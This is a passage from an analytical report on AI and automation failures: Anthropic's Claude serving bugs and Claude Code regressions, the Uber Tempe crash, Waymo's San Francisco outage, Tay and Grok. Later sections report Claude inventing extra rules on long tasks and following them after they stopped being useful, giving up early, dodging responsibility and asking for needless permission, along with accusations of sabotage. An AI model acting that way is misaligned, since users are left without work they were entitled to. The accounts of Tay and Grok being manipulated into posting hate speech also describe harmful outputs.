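The third fault also concerned how the software on TPUs chooses the next token. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random, so a token with probability 0.4 is picked about four times in ten. To avoid nonsense, before picking, the software discards all but the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token.

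In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software for TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround for that case but did not identify a cause until August 2025.

The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculate these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that handles them is built for 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. A *compiler* is a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it can change how the chip does the work so that it runs faster. The compiler for TPUs, XLA, converted some of the 16-bit steps to 32-bit, as its default setting allows. The extra precision caused a problem because only some steps gained it, so different steps could produce different results for which token was the most probable.

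As a simplified example of how a token can get lost this way, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010. A 32-bit step records 0.4010 as the highest probability. The next step keeps only tokens that are at least that probable, but it uses 16-bit numbers, which round the token's probability to 0.4004. It therefore discards the most probable token, which should always pass.

On 26 August (the postmortem also gives 25 August), Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround because the cause seemed fixed.

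The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips or more, and sorting all the probabilities across them is slow. So the software used a shortcut called *approximate top-k*, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may get some of the least probable ones wrong. The speed is normally worth those errors. But the compiler fault sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token altogether. This happened only with certain model configurations and certain *batch sizes*, the number of requests that the chips process together. In a busy service, the batch size can depend on how many other people are sending requests, which may be why the same prompt could work on one try and fail on the next.

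Removing a workaround after repairing the underlying problem is normally good practice, but the engineers wrongly assumed that the symptom had only one cause. Two separate faults could make the best token disappear, and the workaround hid both, so the engineers had no sign of the second while it was in place. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who found it telling that Anthropic's test for the compiler problem only printed its output and did not check it automatically. An automatic check might have helped, but only if someone had run it at the batch sizes that triggered the fault.

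The fault also changed with things that should have been irrelevant, such as which operations ran just before or after it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. An engineer usually looks for the error in a calculation by making the program print intermediate values. But printing adds operations, which may lead the compiler to arrange the work differently, and the fault can then disappear. Ablation has the same problem. If she removes an operation and the failure stops, that operation may have been the cause, or it may only have run near the cause.

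The engineers eventually had a short piece of code that made the shortcut fail on a TPU but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. They sent it to the XLA engineers who had developed the shortcut. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which they had found was no longer prohibitively slow.

Anthropic was more certain of the fault on some models than on others. It confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code there on 4 September. For Opus 3, it relied on user complaints that were consistent with the fault, and it rolled back the code on 12 September. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but they rolled back the code there as a precaution.

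Anthropic had sounded more certain in its earlier public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), which attributed poor answers from both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September to a single fault. If this was the compiler fault, as the dates suggest, Anthropic grew less sure about Sonnet 4 as it investigated further. A bad answer from Sonnet 4 on 30 August might have been caused by any of the three faults, or by none of them, since models also give bad answers when everything is working.

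### March and April 2026

The complaints of spring 2026 were just as mixed. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes one user who found Claude Code slow, another who found it superficial, and a third who wondered whether mixing tasks in a very long conversation had caused the trouble. Some suspected that Anthropic was making the product worse to save money. Anthropic found three changes, only one of which was a programming error.

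| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept erasing earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude can write out its reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much it writes. With the setting on high, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default and told users in a message inside the program. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended medium effort on Hacker News as a sweet spot for most users. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff and reversed it. The company had measured the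 drop in intelligence in advance but misjudged how much people would mind. A small average loss can also include a large loss on the hardest tasks, which are the ones demanding users care about.

The programming error is a better example of an unforeseen failure. At every turn of a conversation, Claude Code resends the whole history to the model, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can use its reasons for each edit. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of recent conversations, called a *cache*, so that the model doesn't have to process the same history every time. Anthropic discards the copy after a period of inactivity, which makes the next message slow and expensive because the model must process everything again. The engineers decided that Claude Code would clear the old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour, to reduce this processing.

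Instead, Claude Code cleared the older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and pick odd tools. Anthropic believes the same error also used up people's allowances too fast, because clearing the reasoning kept making the cached copy useless. Complaints about the allowances had looked unrelated.

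Anthropic describes these stale sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. The Patriot specialists had made a similar guess about users' habits when they thought that no crew would run a battery for so long.

The brevity instruction was meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. It set a limit of 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effects, using a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers removed it on 20 April.

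Anthropic says the instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which resembles OpenAI's claim about the training changes behind GPT-4o's flattery. A test of that claim needs four scores. Let S(a, b) be the model's score, where a is 1 if the prompt contains the brevity instruction and b is 1 if it contains the other changes. Then:

$$\text{interaction} = [S(1,1) - S(0,1)] - [S(1,0) - S(0,0)]$$

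The first bracket is the effect of the instruction in the new prompt, which the ablation seems to have measured at about -3 percent. The second is the instruction's effect without the other changes, which Anthropic did not report. If that was also -3 percent, the instruction did the harm by itself. So the published evidence supports blaming the instruction, but not the claim that combining it with the other changes mattered.

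### Why detection took weeks

Overlapping faults can look like random variation. In 2025, each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the reports pointed to no single cause. In 2026, the three changes reached different users on different schedules. An investigator who looks for one explanation that fits every complaint will find none, and may conclude that users are imagining the problem or that they are seeing normal variation in the model's output. In both cases, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Some customers told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's response that year had left them feeling "gaslit".

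The evaluations were also too noisy. A model might normally solve 70 percent of a set of coding problems, and a change might lower this to 67 percent. If each version attempts 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.9 points, so chance alone often produces a gap that large. Each version would have to attempt nearly 1,900 problems before a 3-point drop amounted to two standard errors. A fault that affects only 0.8 percent of requests would lower the average by just 0.56 points even if all of those requests failed, and detecting that drop by the same standard would take more than 50,000 problems per version. Comparing the two versions problem by problem reduces the number needed. The evaluation must also run through the faulty part of the system, because a test that bypasses the routing software, for example, cannot detect a routing error however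 many problems it includes. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes also hid some of the damage. A coding agent that makes a syntax error can read the error message, fix the code and pass the test. The evaluation then records a success, even though anyone watching would have seen the mistake.

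Anthropic's privacy rules sensibly limit when its staff can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. They also had no good way to connect the complaints they saw online with particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, nobody immediately suspected the load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

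In 2026, many Anthropic staff were not using the version of Claude Code that customers had, so their experience was poor evidence of what customers saw. An internal experiment with how the program queued messages made the caching fault harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public release. If the display change also protected customers, as the postmortem's wording suggests, the caching fault may account for fewer complaints than its severity would imply. Unlike the 2025 postmortem, the 2026 one gives no figures for how many people each change affected.

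### What the engineers found once they could rerun the system

Most of these causes were specific. Anthropic traced the forgetfulness to a clearing step that ran at every turn instead of once, the foreign characters to a wrong setting, and the 3 percent drop to one line of a prompt. It took just over a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching fault, which involved the interaction between Claude Code, the interface to the model and the reasoning feature. Several conditions combined in most of these failures, but engineers still understood them afterwards, partly because they were mostly faults in ordinary software and nobody had to explain what was happening inside a neural network.

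Anthropic had to keep looking for faults after its first repair. It had already reported faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours when it announced two more on 9 September (Willison, 2025). It was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1 then, and three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. If Anthropic had stopped after the first repair, it would have correctly explained some of the complaints, but users would have kept getting bad answers.

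The change that introduced the caching fault had got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff. During the 2026 investigation, the engineers ran Code Review, Anthropic's tool for having Claude check proposed code, on the offending changes to see whether it would catch the fault. When given the code repositories needed for complete context, Opus 4.7 found it, but Opus 4.6 did not.

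This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, and the engineers already knew that the fault existed and which repositories mattered. Anthropic does not report how many times it ran each model or how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised. The number of false alarms matters because a reviewer that objects to everything will also find the fault. Experiments with many failures, covered in a later section, give a better idea of how reliable such investigators are.

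AI systems seem to do well at finding the causes of software problems when they have an exact measure and can rerun the program freely. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) relays Anthropic's account of a two-week effort in which Claude looked for the causes of slowdowns in the company's website and desktop app. Timings varied too much between runs, so Claude counted processor instructions instead, which come out the same every time. In one case, a single em dash or curly quotation mark in a reply made the browser store the whole reply in a different text format, which slowed down the code that colours programming examples. Highlighting a finished block of code could then freeze the page for about a second. A twenty-line change fixed it. An engineer would have been unlikely to guess that punctuation was to blame, but finding the cause took no great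 insight once the measurements were exact, and the quality of a model's answers is much harder to measure that way.

OpenAI's investigation of complaints about Codex, its own coding agent, was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large problem and thought the complaints came from a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults. At least one serious fault remained. According to the developer John Zachary Fitch, a security change in a release on 1 October 2025 had stopped Codex from passing on certain settings that tell programs where to find shared code. Programs often kept running without these settings, but far more slowly, so there was no clear error to report. On 8 January 2026, Fitch sent OpenAI the cause, with measurements and steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the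 release. This is Fitch's own account, but it suggests that when investigators attribute complaints to a combination of small problems, they sometimes have not yet found a large one.

### Complaints left over

It is unclear whether Anthropic's three changes explain everything users noticed in 2026. None was in effect between 10 and 16 April, so if they were the only causes, complaints should have fallen that week, except among people who had not yet installed the fix. Anthropic published no count of complaints by date that could be used to check this.

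Other complaints concerned the period before 4 March. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an audit of her team's use of Claude Code, based on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports its main finding, that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that incidents in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from none in early March to about 10 a day. These results fit Anthropic's explanation fairly well. But according to the audit, the depth of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by about 67 percent by late February, before any of the three changes.

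That figure may overstate how much Claude's reasoning fell. According to commenters in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, the audit included a statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had written it by analysing its own session logs. Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped showing users the model's reasoning in February and that, with this setting on, the saved logs also omitted it. Claude might therefore have mistaken reasoning missing from the logs for reasoning that never happened. Cherny also said that on 9 February Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to reason, and that this would have affected the figure. The postmortem does not mention that change. The logs on users' machines cannot show whether the drop was a gap in the records, a real change in behaviour or some of each.

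InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the brevity instructions stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user's success with a workaround is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation. He was countering five supposed problems at once, and the phrase he quotes, "short and concise", is not in the line Anthropic published, so it may belong to another instruction.

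Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose. The company denied this in both postmortems, and the faults it documented support the denial, although it did deliberately give up some quality for speed when it lowered the default effort. The suspicion became harder to dismiss in June 2026. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the document that accompanied a new model, Fable 5, in which Anthropic said it would use hidden safeguards to limit the model's effectiveness at some AI research. The company withdrew the hidden limits after two days and admitted that concealing them had been wrong, according to *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2026).

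When users again accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning projects that November, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus blamed part of the trouble on overcaution. He said that on long tasks, Claude can invent extra rules for itself and keep following them after they have stopped being useful. Anthropic had also openly restricted the AI research skills of a newer model, Fable 5.2. A researcher's project might therefore stall because of a deliberate limit, an unintended habit or an ordinary mistake, which can all look the same to the researcher. Asking Claude is unlikely to help because, as Breunig points out, a model's apology is not evidence of what went wrong.

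## Driverless cars in situations their designers had not foreseen

Investigators of a fatal car crash have to rely on records and simulations, because they can't rerun the crash the way Anthropic's engineers could rerun their faulty software until they found what was wrong. Both the records and the simulations were unusually good after a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

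Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, was driving itself. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). This US agency investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal fault.

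### The last six seconds

Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The car was traveling at 44 mph and could have stopped in roughly 70 feet under full braking. There was plenty of time to stop, but the software kept misclassifying her and predicting her path incorrectly.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
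|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
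| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal for that type of object and the positions where it had already detected this one. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to travel along the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. With only one position left, it could not calculate a speed, so it usually assumed that the object was stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that showed she was moving.

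Uber had also not programmed the software to assume that pedestrians might cross the road away from a crossing. The software could still predict from a person's movement that they would do this, but only if it consistently recognised them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that, and only hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road) and how quickly it could increase the braking. When avoiding a crash would require exceeding these limits, the software delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator was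 supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not sound an alert when this delay began.

After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gently and sound an alarm. The car therefore reacted most weakly in the worst emergencies. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

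### The other protections

The Volvo came with a factory system that detected pedestrians and braked automatically, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other. The brakes also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

A camera inside the car showed that the operator spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone's records showed that it was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

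Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, still used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber could have checked the cabin videos for inattentive operators but rarely did. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car if someone was in it.

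The NTSB determined that the *probable cause* was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

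### Would changing one thing have saved her?

An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the street lights were bright enough for a driver to see her. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and begin to react. The driver may have had even longer, because the calculation seems to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, and a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time.

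Volvo's braking system would probably have saved Herzberg too. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her walk across the road, and its system avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, it slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, repeated the crash on a closed course with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. Uber could not safely have just left the system on, because its own radar and braking conflicted with Volvo's. It could have fixed these conflicts before testing on public roads, as it did afterwards by changing its radar's frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority.

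It is harder to say which fault in Uber's own software mattered. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things by then, and the simulation does not separate their effects. Programming the old software to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere would have done little alone, because it did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Keeping her earlier positions seems more likely to have helped, but even when the old software had a few positions to work with, it classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

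The braking rules combined in a similar way. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the software would still not have braked hard, because it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. If Uber had also removed the rule against braking hard in that situation, the software could still have increased the braking only gradually. Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph, and the extra fraction of a second might have let her walk clear. An engineer who tested these three changes one at a time could therefore easily conclude that none of them was important.

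The effects of better supervision are more speculative. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg or discouraged the operator from watching television. Checking the cabin videos would have helped only if this operator had already used her phone on earlier shifts, and investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed any video of her. A dedicated safety manager might have questioned several of these decisions, but nobody can simulate what such a manager would have done.

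Arizona's contribution to the crash was the least direct. Pennsylvania wrote its own guidance partly in response to the crash. It asks companies testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a lone operator extra training. Herzberg might still have died if Arizona had had a similar rule, because Uber could have complied by giving its operators more training.

Herzberg would also have lived if she had used the crosswalk 380 feet away. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement. However, the median had decorative brickwork that looked like a path, though signs told people not to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash, but the board did not list the brickwork as a cause.

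This case largely resembles the wet forest, where the fire needed both the lightning and the match. Either an attentive operator or working factory brakes would probably have saved Herzberg, so the lack of each is a but-for cause. The but-for test gives no reason to call one the probable cause and the other a contributing factor. The board may have put the operator first because she broke a clear rule, but it also says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. She had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving. If inattention is to be expected in such a job, then Uber's decision to depend on one person's attention is at least as good a candidate for the probable cause, by Halpern's account of how people pick out causes.

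Uber had foreseen that its cars might encounter jaywalkers, but it relied on the operator to handle the situation. It trained operators on a closed course with dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones on the road. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". Possibly nobody had foreseen how changing classifications would make the software lose track of a person pushing a bicycle, but a fairly simple test could have revealed it.

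### Blame and the nearest human

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has argued that this kind of outcome is common. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human closest to an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, that person can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Much in the Tempe case supports her argument. Uber removed the second operator, switched off the factory brakes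 and wrote software that left emergencies to the person behind the wheel without warning her in time.

But this operator had more control than the people Elish is most concerned about. She could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake, and Uber's training had covered the ban on phones. A confused pilot who has to take over a failing aircraft from the autopilot with seconds to spare is a much more sympathetic case. Nor did the operator take all the blame. The board criticised Uber at length, Arizona suspended the company's testing, and Uber closed its Tempe operation. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a crime, which is a narrower question than why someone died. In civil cases, juries can divide the fault between a driver and a manufacturer.

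Elish's argument is more convincing as a warning about what people do after they find someone to blame. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, point out that the test car was expected to fail sometimes, so the important failure was in the safeguards around it. They go too far in saying that the board declared Uber's safety culture the official cause, since the board listed it as a contributing factor. But Uber's later changes support their main point, and prosecuting the operator would not have produced them. Uber returned to two people per car, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

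### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator inside, but in an unclear situation a car can send a question to remote staff and use their answer to help select its next action. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of these cars stopped in the road.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 that evening to say that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

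Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars occasionally asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

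Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 800 cars on the road, about the size of the Bay Area fleet reported by Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. In any given minute, each moving car has a 1 percent chance of needing help, and each request takes one member of staff a minute to answer. The fleet sends about 8 requests a minute. If the cars need help independently of each other, 20 staff will almost always be enough, because a minute with more than 20 requests is extremely rare.

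Suppose a power cut raises the chance to 5 percent. A single car still drives without help for 19 minutes out of 20, and anyone testing one car would probably be satisfied. But the fleet now sends 40 requests a minute, and the staff can answer only 20. After ten minutes, about 160 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait about eight minutes. If nothing else changes, the queue stops growing only when half the fleet is stopped, because the 400 cars still moving send 20 requests a minute.

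The cars drove independently but had become tightly coupled because they relied on the same staff. Stopping to contact staff is safe for one car on a quiet street, but dangerous when many cars do it at once and fire engines need to get past. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

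Waymo's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the company did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the waiting times. Waymo says that the outage and the disabled lights were the main cause of the gridlock and that its own delays contributed "in some cases". Traffic jams may have stopped some cars that were not waiting for an answer. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, it emerged at a later public hearing that Waymo's cars had stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day. People had to remove about 60 of the cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures suggest a more serious problem than Waymo's account does, but they do not show how many stops the backlog caused.

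### What changed afterwards

Within days, Waymo announced an update that gives its cars information about local power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police. A backlog is less likely if the cars send fewer requests to remote staff. But those requests were a safety measure, so Waymo also has to be confident that the cars will make good decisions without the answers, and it did not publish any evidence that they will.

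The update also covers only power cuts, and other emergencies could produce the same rush of requests. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules requiring backup for remote staff. Their comments appear in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), which also reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission were looking into the incident. The DMV was already writing rules for remote drivers.

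Neither regulator appears to have published findings on the cause. In August 2026, the Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service, including to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The approval does not establish that Waymo has fixed the problem, and no public test has shown how the updated cars and remote staff would handle another outage of that size.

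Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, at least a few at a time, but had not provided enough help for a whole fleet facing them at once. In its account, Waymo does not say whether anyone had considered that possibility and thought it unlikely, or nobody had thought of it. Either way, the problem was foreseeable, because large power cuts are a known risk in a city that expects earthquakes, and Waymo knew how many cars and remote staff it had. A simulation of the whole fleet might have exposed the problem, but tests of individual cars would probably have missed it, however many junctions they covered.

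Waymo has since had trouble with construction zones, another familiar feature of the road. In November 2026, the DMV ordered its cars off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The company said the order followed encounters with these zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

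## Failures set off by hostile users: Tay, Grok and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Nobody was trying to make the cars in Tempe and San Francisco fail, but some AI failures are set off by hostile users. The attacker is one of several contributing factors in these failures, because an attack works only if the system allows it. The other factors are easy to overlook once the attacker has been identified, although developers can usually do more about them than about the attacker.

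Halpern's forest fire example suggests why companies name the attacker as the cause anyway. People pick out whatever seems abnormal, which in a fire is the match rather than the oxygen. To a company that has just been attacked, the attack seems abnormal, like the match. But hostile users are nearly always present on a public social network, which makes them more like the oxygen.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated a cheerful young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day, users had prompted it to post hate speech. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*.

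A Microsoft spokesperson first blamed a coordinated effort by some users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He still blamed a coordinated attack but took full responsibility for Microsoft's failure to foresee it.

Microsoft stress-tested Tay under various conditions before the release to make talking to it a positive experience, according to Lee, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*. He also said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse. For example, Tay had scripted replies for controversial topics, according to Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. Lee admitted to a "critical oversight" about this particular attack but did not say how the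 attack worked.

Many outsiders believed that users had told Tay to repeat after them and that it then learned the phrases, according to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*. If Tay only repeated the phrases, users wrote the offensive words, and Microsoft could have fixed the problem by removing one command. If Tay also learned them, it could have used a few users' words in replies to people who had done nothing wrong, and removing the command would not have removed what it had already learned. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and ended by generating offensive posts of its own, which is consistent with Tay having learned from them.

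Coordination among users could explain why the abuse grew so fast, but not why Tay published it, since a single user could have got an offensive tweet out of a bot that repeats whatever users send it. *Tay*, an essay on a Harvard site, suggests that Microsoft attracted destructive users by presenting Tay as entertainment and might have attracted fewer by asking people to help with AI research. That is plausible but untested, and fewer hostile users might still have been enough to make Tay publish offensive tweets.

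Williams and Yampolskiy rate Tay high on both of Perrow's scales, complexity and coupling, because conversations on a social network are hard to predict and Tay's tweets went out within seconds. They argue that a person checking every tweet before publication would have kept the failure from the public. At ten seconds a tweet, checking Tay's 96,000 tweets would have taken about 267 hours, or 11 people working for 24 hours. Microsoft could have afforded that for an experiment, although the delay would have made Tay less fun to talk to.

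Tay's failure probably required both the hostile users and Microsoft's decision to publish the bot's replies automatically, and Microsoft could control only the decision.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies in public when users of X, formerly Twitter, tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, after a character in a 1992 video game. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdogan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

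xAI gave a much more detailed explanation than Microsoft had given for Tay. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the company's statement in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the bot. The update unexpectedly brought old, abandoned code back into use, which added a set of instructions to those the model normally received. The old code had apparently been a latent fault until then.

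The added instructions ran to eleven lines. Some encouraged Grok to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and not to fear offending people. Others dealt with style, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI says the instructions led Grok to prioritise engaging replies over its other values and to reinforce attitudes users had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched off Grok's public replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

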